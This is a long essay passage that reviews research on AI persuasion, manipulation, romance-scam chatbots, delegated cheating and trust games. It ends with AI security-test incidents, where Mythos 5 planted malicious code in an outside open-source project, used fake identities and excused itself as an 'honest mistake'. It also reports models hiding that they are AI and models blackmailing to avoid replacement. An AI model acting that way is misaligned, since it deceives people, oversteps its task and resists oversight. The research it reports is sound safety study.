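Getting people to act on an opinion seems to work differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used models to ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of mother pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, talking to a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

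Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to improve people's opinion of a petition but the worst way to get them to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Appeals to empathy and moral outrage fell between the best and the worst. Emotional skill may therefore help more with action than with opinion, although no strategy stood far above the others. The models mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause, which is less worrying than changing their values.

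Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether a model could raise money in their contest with human persuaders. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for Save the Children asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers. People also rated Claude as more empathetic, but they rated it higher on everything else the researchers asked about, so the empathy ratings may only reflect that Claude had persuaded them.

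### Attempted and successful manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured attempts at manipulation separately from their results, because a change of mind doesn't show whether the persuasion was fair. They call how often a model attempts manipulation its propensity, and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour its efficacy. They argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass their ability to reason.

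The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, chose between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards instead of using AI. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as making them favour the riskier fund, and instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

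The researchers measured propensity by having another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and maligning other groups. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had not. This supports step 3 of the argument, which concerns goals that manipulation can serve, because a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulative replies without a request for them.

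But using more of these tactics usually didn't change more minds. On policy, both versions of the AI persuaded more people than the cards did, with no clear difference between the two versions. The manipulative version did have an advantage in strengthening people's existing views about the funds and in reversing their choice of supplement. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement.

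Some tactics may backfire. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of manipulation, because even a manipulative conversation contains ordinary arguments. It does show that a safety test needs to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics, such as guilt trips, and how often it changes people's minds. If the test counted only the tactics, it would miss a model that misled people by calmly listing false claims. It would also penalise a model for giving someone good reasons if it counted only changed minds.

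### The secret experiment on Reddit

The participants in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. To study AI persuasion on people who were unaware of it, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum had 3.8 million members and that the bots posted more than 1,700 comments.

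The bots also used false identities, including those of a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read the comments before posting them to check that none were harmful or unethical, but they evidently didn't consider the false identities a problem.

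The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators what they had done. They apologised for breaking its rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was too important not to study, "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators told members in late April 2025.

Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it said the lead researcher had received a warning. Reddit's chief lawyer then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the researchers would not publish their results (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted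 Secret AI Experiment*).

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI's posts were three to six times more persuasive than people's. Without a published study, it is hard to know how much of this came from the AI's arguments and how much from the personal histories it invented. Someone who claims to have survived an assault has an authority on the subject that a list of facts can't give. The members had asked for arguments and might well have accepted some from an openly labelled AI, but they had not agreed to let an AI claim that authority by posing as a survivor.

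### Reasons to doubt a flood of persuasion

Well before most of these experiments, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, yet most people saw few of them. A small number of strongly partisan or distrustful people consumed most misinformation because they wanted it. On this view, AI can increase the supply of misinformation but not the demand for it, and it can't give people more time to read. Reliable news was also so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for misinformation to overtake it.

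The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of the three authors, is known for arguing that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. He thinks we compare new claims with what we already believe, look for good reasons, and consider whether the speaker might want to mislead us.

Some later evidence fits this view. People's opinions of presidential candidates, about whom they already knew a lot, shifted by only a few points, and appeals to fear and guilt seem to have put some people off. The main result was that people respond more to evidence than to charm, which is roughly what Mercier would expect of a sensible listener.

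But a sensible listener also needs to notice when the evidence is false. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people thought they had been lied to. Accurate and inaccurate claims also persuaded about equally well. This is understandable, because a model that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation makes one about every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check.

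In the September 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Most of the effect of a single chat therefore fades, but it is striking that any of it remained after so long. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which matters because people use chatbots every week.

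The sceptics' strongest point is probably that a campaign would struggle to get most voters to spend ten minutes arguing with a bot, whereas the researchers paid their participants to talk. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48–75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods are easier to scale.

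Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. Suppose a candidate's chatbot talks to 2% of voters and moves them 3 points towards her. The average movement across all voters is 0.06 points. If her opponent's equally good chatbot reaches 1.5% of voters, the net movement is 0.015 points, and if two thirds of that fades within a month, 0.005 points remain.

This works only if both sides have a similar chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying the models could decide which positions the models argue for, so power might pass from the campaigns to the supplier. Even if two misleading campaigns leave the vote unchanged, voters on both sides may come to believe more false claims.

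The 2023 article is also about content that people come across, such as articles and images. It excludes, in a footnote, the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then misinform them, calling this "entirely speculative at the moment". Companion apps and romance fraud have since made it less speculative. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to exchange messages with people. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and those who ask about something they care about are already paying attention.

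None of the main experiments tested a persuader that people had known for months and were fond of. DeepMind's researchers list companionship and romance among the settings that still need study. An AI companion might persuade people through affection, which is the worry behind the sociopathy argument, even though the chatbots in these experiments persuaded people mostly through facts.

### Conspiracy theories and common ground

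The ability to produce relevant facts quickly can also help correct mistaken beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A model then responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This is encouraging for both Mercier's view and AI, because many people had thought that facts couldn't change conspiracy believers' minds.

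Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others which found that models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The benefit of the first experiment therefore depended on the researchers telling the model to argue for the truth. What people would have heard otherwise also matters, as Tappin argued about flattery, and much political campaigning by humans is already selective or misleading.

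A model can also help people who disagree find common ground, without arguing for either side. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups in the UK discuss divisive subjects such as Brexit and immigration. Each member wrote an opinion, and a model drafted a statement it predicted the whole group could accept. The members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

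Using AI as a mediator avoids much of what is wrong with the Reddit experiment, because the group's members know what the model is for and can reject what it writes. It also requires considerable cognitive empathy, since the model has to work out what people on both sides would accept. The model could still steer the group by leaving out one member's objection, but that member would read the draft and could complain.

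## Trust between people when one side may be a machine

The groups who used Google DeepMind's mediator knew that a machine was drafting their statements. The philosopher Daniel Dennett feared machines that people would mistake for humans. In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he called them "counterfeit people", and Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted the law to ban making them and passing them on, as it does with counterfeit money.

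*The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces Dennett's argument that people can consent to their government only if they are well informed, and that counterfeit people would confuse them by exploiting their "most irresistible fears and anxieties". The persuasion experiments give this limited support, because the models in them changed minds mostly with facts.

The comparison with money suggests another danger. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it, but once enough forgeries are circulating, shopkeepers start refusing good notes too. Counterfeit people could likewise make people distrust honest strangers, as in the worked example on faked warmth. This would happen only if machines can pass for friends and people respond by trusting one another less.

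### A week on WhatsApp

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, largely by following scripts. One worker described being taught to provide "emotional value".

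All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than the fees for using a model.

The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust. They enrolled 32 people, mostly through a university, to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Ten withdrew, leaving 22. The participants thought both strangers were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It made typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. Both strangers followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the seventh day, each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless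 app.

Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner overall, and a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1% of such studies (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, while the difference in reliability could have been due to chance. The AI also got 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partner.

With 22 participants, those percentages mean ten people and four people. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The apps were also different, because the AI recommended a productivity tool while the human recommended a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, whereas a real scammer has months of practice and may face violence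 for missing a quota.

The AI may have won mostly by paying attention. Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and one praised it as "a very good listener". It also benefited from lying about what it was, since Kleinert and colleagues found that an AI created more closeness than a person only when people believed it was human.

An instruction was enough to make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 hide that they were AI. The researchers asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and all 300 answers kept up the pretence. Safety filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance scams, because the messages were friendly. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classed a message that said "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

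Some participants had doubts during the week. One asked a new friend about using AI, and believed him when he said he was typing between work tasks. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that people can spot an AI fairly well if they know to look for one and have a human to compare it with, which nobody gets in a real scam.

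### What the FBI counts

In its report on 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. Fraudsters used fake profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos that imitated public figures or relatives. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, older adults lost $352 million of the total.

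These are large sums but a small part of online crime. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports total losses of $20.877 billion from more than a million complaints, so AI was involved in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss in an AI case was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, perhaps because investment scams accounted for so much of the money ($632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

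The FBI also lists losses by type of crime, whether or not AI was involved. Romance and similar confidence scams cost victims $929 million in 2025, and impersonation of government officials cost them $797.9 million. These figures don't show how much AI contributed, because victims who never suspected a machine wouldn't report one. The FBI accepts that its AI total may be too low. But some victims may also blame AI for messages a person wrote, and many of those who were deceived using AI might have lost the money to a human fraudster anyway. The figures cover only one year, so they can't show a trend.

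### Games with a machine on the other side

Economists test whether AI makes people trust too little, which fraud figures don't measure, by paying people to play simple games. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran the largest such experiment, with 2,905 players and another 647 people who tried to spot the AI's decisions. In each pair, ChatGPT could make the decision for one player, who still kept the winnings, so anyone who treated the AI badly was hurting that player.

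| Game | How it works | When a person decides | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sender | You may send 2 coins, which triple on the way, and hope your partner returns some | 74% send | 62% send |
| Trust game, receiver | You choose how many of the 6 coins to return | 2.55 returned | 2.35 returned |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect | 56% cooperate | 49% cooperate |
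| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays best if your partner does too, and worst if not | 76% cooperate | 70% cooperate |
| Coordination game | Both earn more if they pick the same planet without talking | 69% pick the most popular | 60% pick the most popular |
| Ultimatum game | You offer a share of 10 coins, and if your partner refuses, neither gets anything | 4.81 offered | 4.53 offered |

People trusted, cooperated and shared less in every game when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. Some of this caution was unnecessary, because the January 2023 version of ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, although it returned little in the trust game.

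Another result bears more directly on Dennett's warning. When players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they showed as much trust as they did with a person. They did so even though they expected others to hand decisions to the AI, and players did hand over 41% of them. Trust fell when players were told they were dealing with the AI, so labels that protect people from deception might also make them less cooperative.

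This is reassuring about people's initial trust, but it doesn't show what happens to that trust after they have been cheated. Players got no feedback between games, so they could not learn that their trust had been misplaced.

Suspecting a particular person of using AI may do more harm than knowing that AI is in general use. PsyPost's *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (2023) describes experiments in which pairs of people discussed a policy issue through an app that could suggest AI-written replies. People rated partners who used the suggestions as more cooperative, but thought worse of partners they suspected of using them. Someone who writes polished, cheerful messages without AI could therefore lose some goodwill unfairly.

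### When people cooperate with AI after all

Researchers call people's reluctance to cooperate with machines the "machine penalty". Several experiments from 2026 suggest that it can disappear, especially if the machine can talk.

Anwar and Georgalos (*Playing Against the Machine*, 2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. When they could chat with the AI once before each game, they cooperated in 84%. Chatting before every round added almost nothing. People who chatted that often with a human partner cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though this gap faded with practice.

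People also seemed less cautious with the AI. Against a human, the most common strategy was tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Against the AI, it was to cooperate whatever happened (40% of players, compared with 15% against a human). The strategies are hard to tell apart when almost everyone cooperates. Still, it made sense to be less cautious, because GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. An AI trained to make money from its partners could exploit people who had learned to be less cautious from playing with more cooperative AIs. Players carried out only about half of their threats to punish, which would make them easier to exploit.

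In a larger experiment, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short chat each time. In one version, people knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the AI was selfish, wholly cooperative or "fair", meaning it balanced both sides' interests but slightly favoured its own. Only the fair AI got as much cooperation as a human did, even though it sometimes broke its promises. The cooperative AI never broke a promise, and some people saw that as a chance to exploit it.

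When people played with one another, how trustworthy a partner seemed helped predict cooperation, but when they played with an AI, how intelligent it seemed mattered more. People also broke promises to every kind of AI more often than to humans. Their cooperation with AI looks more like respect for a partner that might retaliate than like moral trust. The fair AI succeeded, but its occasional broken promises may not be the reason, because the three kinds of AI may have differed in other ways.

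### Do the habits carry over?

Step 6 of the argument also predicts that people will treat each other as they have learned to treat machines. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits formed with chatbots spread from person to person. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 study that found that people's behavior when playing with a bot carried over to some extent to later play between humans.

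Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found that people cooperated about as much when they were told a bot was an AI as when they were told it was human. Their 236 participants played a public goods game in groups of three people and one program. Each player received 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by half before the group split it equally. Some groups heard that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all. Participants then played a prisoner's dilemma with someone from their group, and neither the label nor the program's earlier generosity or selfishness made a detectable difference to how they played.

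Players in the public goods game saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was freeloading. That makes the result more relevant to taxes or crowded roads than to private conversations. Ten rounds with an anonymous program are also a weak test of a habit someone might form over years with a companion app.

### Cheating through a machine

AI can make people less honest with each other without deceiving anyone itself, if people use it to do what they wouldn't do in person. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

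Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program. When they had to write a rule for each number, about 75% told it to be honest. When they trained it by choosing a set of examples, about 50% chose the honest one. When they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% set it fully to accuracy. The results were almost the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to use the program. The 15% figure probably overstates the dishonesty, because the researchers counted every other position on the dial as at least partial cheating. Even so, people cheated more when they didn't have to state the lie explicitly.

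The results were milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with chatbots. About a quarter of people asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked it of machines no more than of human helpers. Human helpers carried out only about 25–40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about declaring income for tax.

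This is some of the best evidence for step 2, the claim that AI lacks a concern that would restrain it. A dishonest boss often needs an employee's help, and some employees refuse. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly didn't refuse. Adding a specific ban to the end of the user's message was the most effective remedy, while a general reminder about fairness did little for the three newer models. Companies have since replaced all four models. A trained rule against cheating could also restrain a model as a scruple would, but only if the model followed it even when the user wanted it to cheat.

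Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must save enough together to avoid a likely loss for everyone. One possible reason the result differs from the die-roll task is that nobody in that task depended on anyone else, whereas in the group game someone who chooses a program in advance can't become greedy or resentful halfway through.

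### Byrnes and Barnett on why people are honest

In a 2024 forum post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett proposed giving future AI agents some legal rights, such as the right to own property, so that they could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive us. Steven Byrnes, who predicts that superintelligent AI would be ruthless by default, discussed the sources of human honesty in a comment on the post that December.

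On 10 December, Byrnes wrote that people in our culture "rarely work hard to brainstorm deceptive and adversarial strategies". He thinks this is because nearly everyone badly wants to fit in, a desire he called "load-bearing" for the economy and society. He saw no reason to expect powerful AI to share it.

Barnett replied the same day that people avoid such strategies mainly because they tend to fail. If cheating reliably worked, he argued, others would copy it until deception became normal. His example was students, many of whom cheat with ChatGPT because it works. He argued that societies respond by changing their rules so that cheating no longer works. Schools, for instance, might require students to work under supervision and without AI.

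Byrnes answered on 12 December that theft never occurs to him, so he doesn't weigh it up and decide against it. He suspects that anyone who studied theft or fraud for months, as seriously as economics, would find ways to profit with little chance of being caught. He described a scientist he knew, a pathological liar who had become head of research at a major university. He thinks rules work because about 99% of people feel strongly about them and will punish the rest, even when they end up somewhat worse off themselves. If 99% were sociopaths, you couldn't count on the police, judges and tax inspectors who enforce the rules.

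The two men were arguing about future AI with goals of its own, but their disagreement also matters for present AI. If Byrnes is right, much of our safety comes from few people bothering to look for ways to cheat, and a machine can do that search for them.

The die-roll experiments mostly support Byrnes. Lying paid equally well in every version and was never punished, yet the share of honest people ranged from 95% to about 15%. Incentives can't explain that difference. Something in people's minds stopped them from typing a false number, and it was much weaker when they only had to turn a dial. Some participants may have been honest because they saw the rolls on a screen and thought the researchers could check. The human helpers who gave up money rather than cheat also fit Byrnes's view. Barnett could fairly reply that these stakes were a few cents, and that people's scruples might be the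 product of centuries of rules.

### Whether societies adapt

Some evidence supports Barnett's other claim, that societies respond when cheating becomes easy. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation scores once AI could write a good cover letter. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that sales of blue books, the booklets in which American students write exams by hand, had risen 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley's student store. AI was a major reason, though some of the rise may be due to the return of in-person exams after the pandemic.

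Large British banks also began in 2020 to tell customers whether the name they had entered matched the account they were about to pay. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer. These measures show that institutions can respond to impersonation, but they address fraud in general, and the name check is older than ChatGPT. The refunds also don't cover payments in cryptocurrency, which romance-baiting gangs prefer.

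In the United States, the FBI contacts people who seem to be victims of an ongoing fraud. HSToday reports that this programme has warned more than 8,000 victims and saved them over $500 million. That helped the people it reached, but investment fraud alone cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025. The FBI also urges everyone to "Take a Beat", or pause and look for warning signs, and has suggested that families agree on a secret word in case someone clones a relative's voice. It is unclear how many families have a secret word or would remember to ask for it in a panic.

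Fraudsters adapt too. A video call used to be a sensible way to check on an online admirer. At least three quarters of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI described synthetic media such as face-swapping, which lets a scammer pass a brief "verification" call. Barnett's argument holds only if defenders keep up, and the burden of doing so falls on everyone, including the student with bad handwriting and the lonely man whose new friend really is camera-shy.

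People increasingly ask chatbots who was in the right, so machines may influence even reputation, which might seem safer to rely on because it rests on behaviour over time. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge more than 40,000 invented decisions, then used a mathematical model to study how cooperation might change in a population that adopted the language models' standards. If many people took their view of a neighbour from the same few language models, an error in those models would affect many reputations at once.

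### What surveys of trust can tell us

If AI were already wearing down trust between people, surveys might show it. The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1972 whether most people can be trusted. The share who said yes fell from 46% that year to 34% in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2023 and 2024, the share was again 34%.

Language models can't have caused the long decline in trust, and there was no sign of a further drop in the first year or two after they spread. This is only weak evidence that they are harmless, because far fewer people used chatbots in 2023 than do now, and average trust usually changes slowly. If trust did fall in the next few years, it would be hard to blame AI in particular, because inequality, political conflict and social media could also contribute.

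Asking whether most people can be trusted may not measure the kind of trust that Dennett was worried about. A woman might stop answering messages from strangers, and hang up when her grandson calls from an unfamiliar number, because she doubts that she is dealing with a person. She might still say that most people can be trusted.

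## AI agents that pressured software maintainers

National surveys are too coarse to show how AI is affecting trust, but the effect may be easier to see in a small institution, such as an open-source software project. Anyone may read the project's code, use it and offer improvements. Its maintainers, many of them unpaid, decide which changes to accept. They often know a contributor only by an account name and some past work. Companies and governments then run the software.

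People exploited this trust before AI could. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the volunteer was too slow. Jia Tan became a maintainer and hid a back door in the software. The engineer Andres Freund found it in March 2024 only because logins were taking half a second too long. In 2026, AI agents pressured maintainers in two cases, one during a government test and one on the open internet.

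### The test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how dangerous advanced models could be by giving them hacking challenges. In one challenge, an agent had to break into a small simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI ran this challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. To see the most the models could do, AISI gave them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks.

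Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, and concluded that it could reach the machine by planting malicious code there. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

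Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted the code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. An outside developer opened some of the code in a secure environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then invented a second person to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, Mythos 5 blamed an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct the code while trying to add the malicious part again. It was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

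A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because human vigilance rather than a technical barrier stopped the agents.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled them, and an agent told to hack something may well treat deception as part of the job. However, nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, though nobody had forbidden it either, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary for a model whose developer had trained it to behave well. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since they also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

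### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Both replayed the run from chosen moments with a simulated internet, so that nobody could be hurt.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) gives AISI's full results. Each replay started from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task regularly condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the maintainer.

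After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions about the harm. The researchers then added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

This looks a lot like the psychopaths in Blair's study, who could state a moral rule without giving it much weight. The comparison is imperfect, because a psychopath knows that his victim is real, whereas Mythos 5 often argued in its explanations that the maintainer was not. About 90% of its answers cited as evidence a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, as many real projects do. In 12% of answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although it was 2026. It sometimes reasoned that no proper exercise would require an attack on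 a real stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be real.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments of this kind, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they don't have enough information about its training to check this.

People reason like this too. A man who finds a wallet and wants to keep it may decide that the owner must be rich. He needs that excuse only because he has some scruples about stealing. Mythos 5 seems to have had something that worked like a scruple. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, the model began the attack 83% of the time. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack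 was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the attack had gathered a kind of "momentum".

The two investigations seem to disagree about whether mentioning real people helps. This may be because AISI's replays began when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and had already done much of the preparation. It may also be because Anthropic put the concern about harm into the model's reasoning, while AISI supplied facts and left the model to work out why they mattered. Models often failed to do so, and only 11–57% of the replays with attacks, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

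Step 2 of the argument, that AI has no concern that would restrain it, therefore needs qualifying. Mythos 5 had a restraint that could stop it during planning but rarely did later. The excuses also make such behaviour harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

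### Newer models and the problem of tests

AISI also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would attack people outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't try. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
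|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had rates of zero, but Opus 5.5 usually held back because the attack was wrong or forbidden, while GPT-5.5 usually held back because it expected the attack to fail. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be an underestimate, because the model ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

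Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. Anthropic's own replays also showed an improvement, with newer models starting the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in 2% of runs. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't tell whether the models behave better or are better at recognising tests.

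GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought no real person was involved. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person after wrongly concluding that he was simulated, so a model's belief that its target isn't real does little to excuse an attack.

The same problem arose in Anthropic's blackmail tests, published as *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. As in the kind of scenario described earlier, a model that is about to be replaced learns of an executive's affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him 96% of the time. In another, Anthropic asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The final version of Claude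 Sonnet 4.5 recognised the scenario as a test so readily that Anthropic's emotion researchers had to use an earlier version.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

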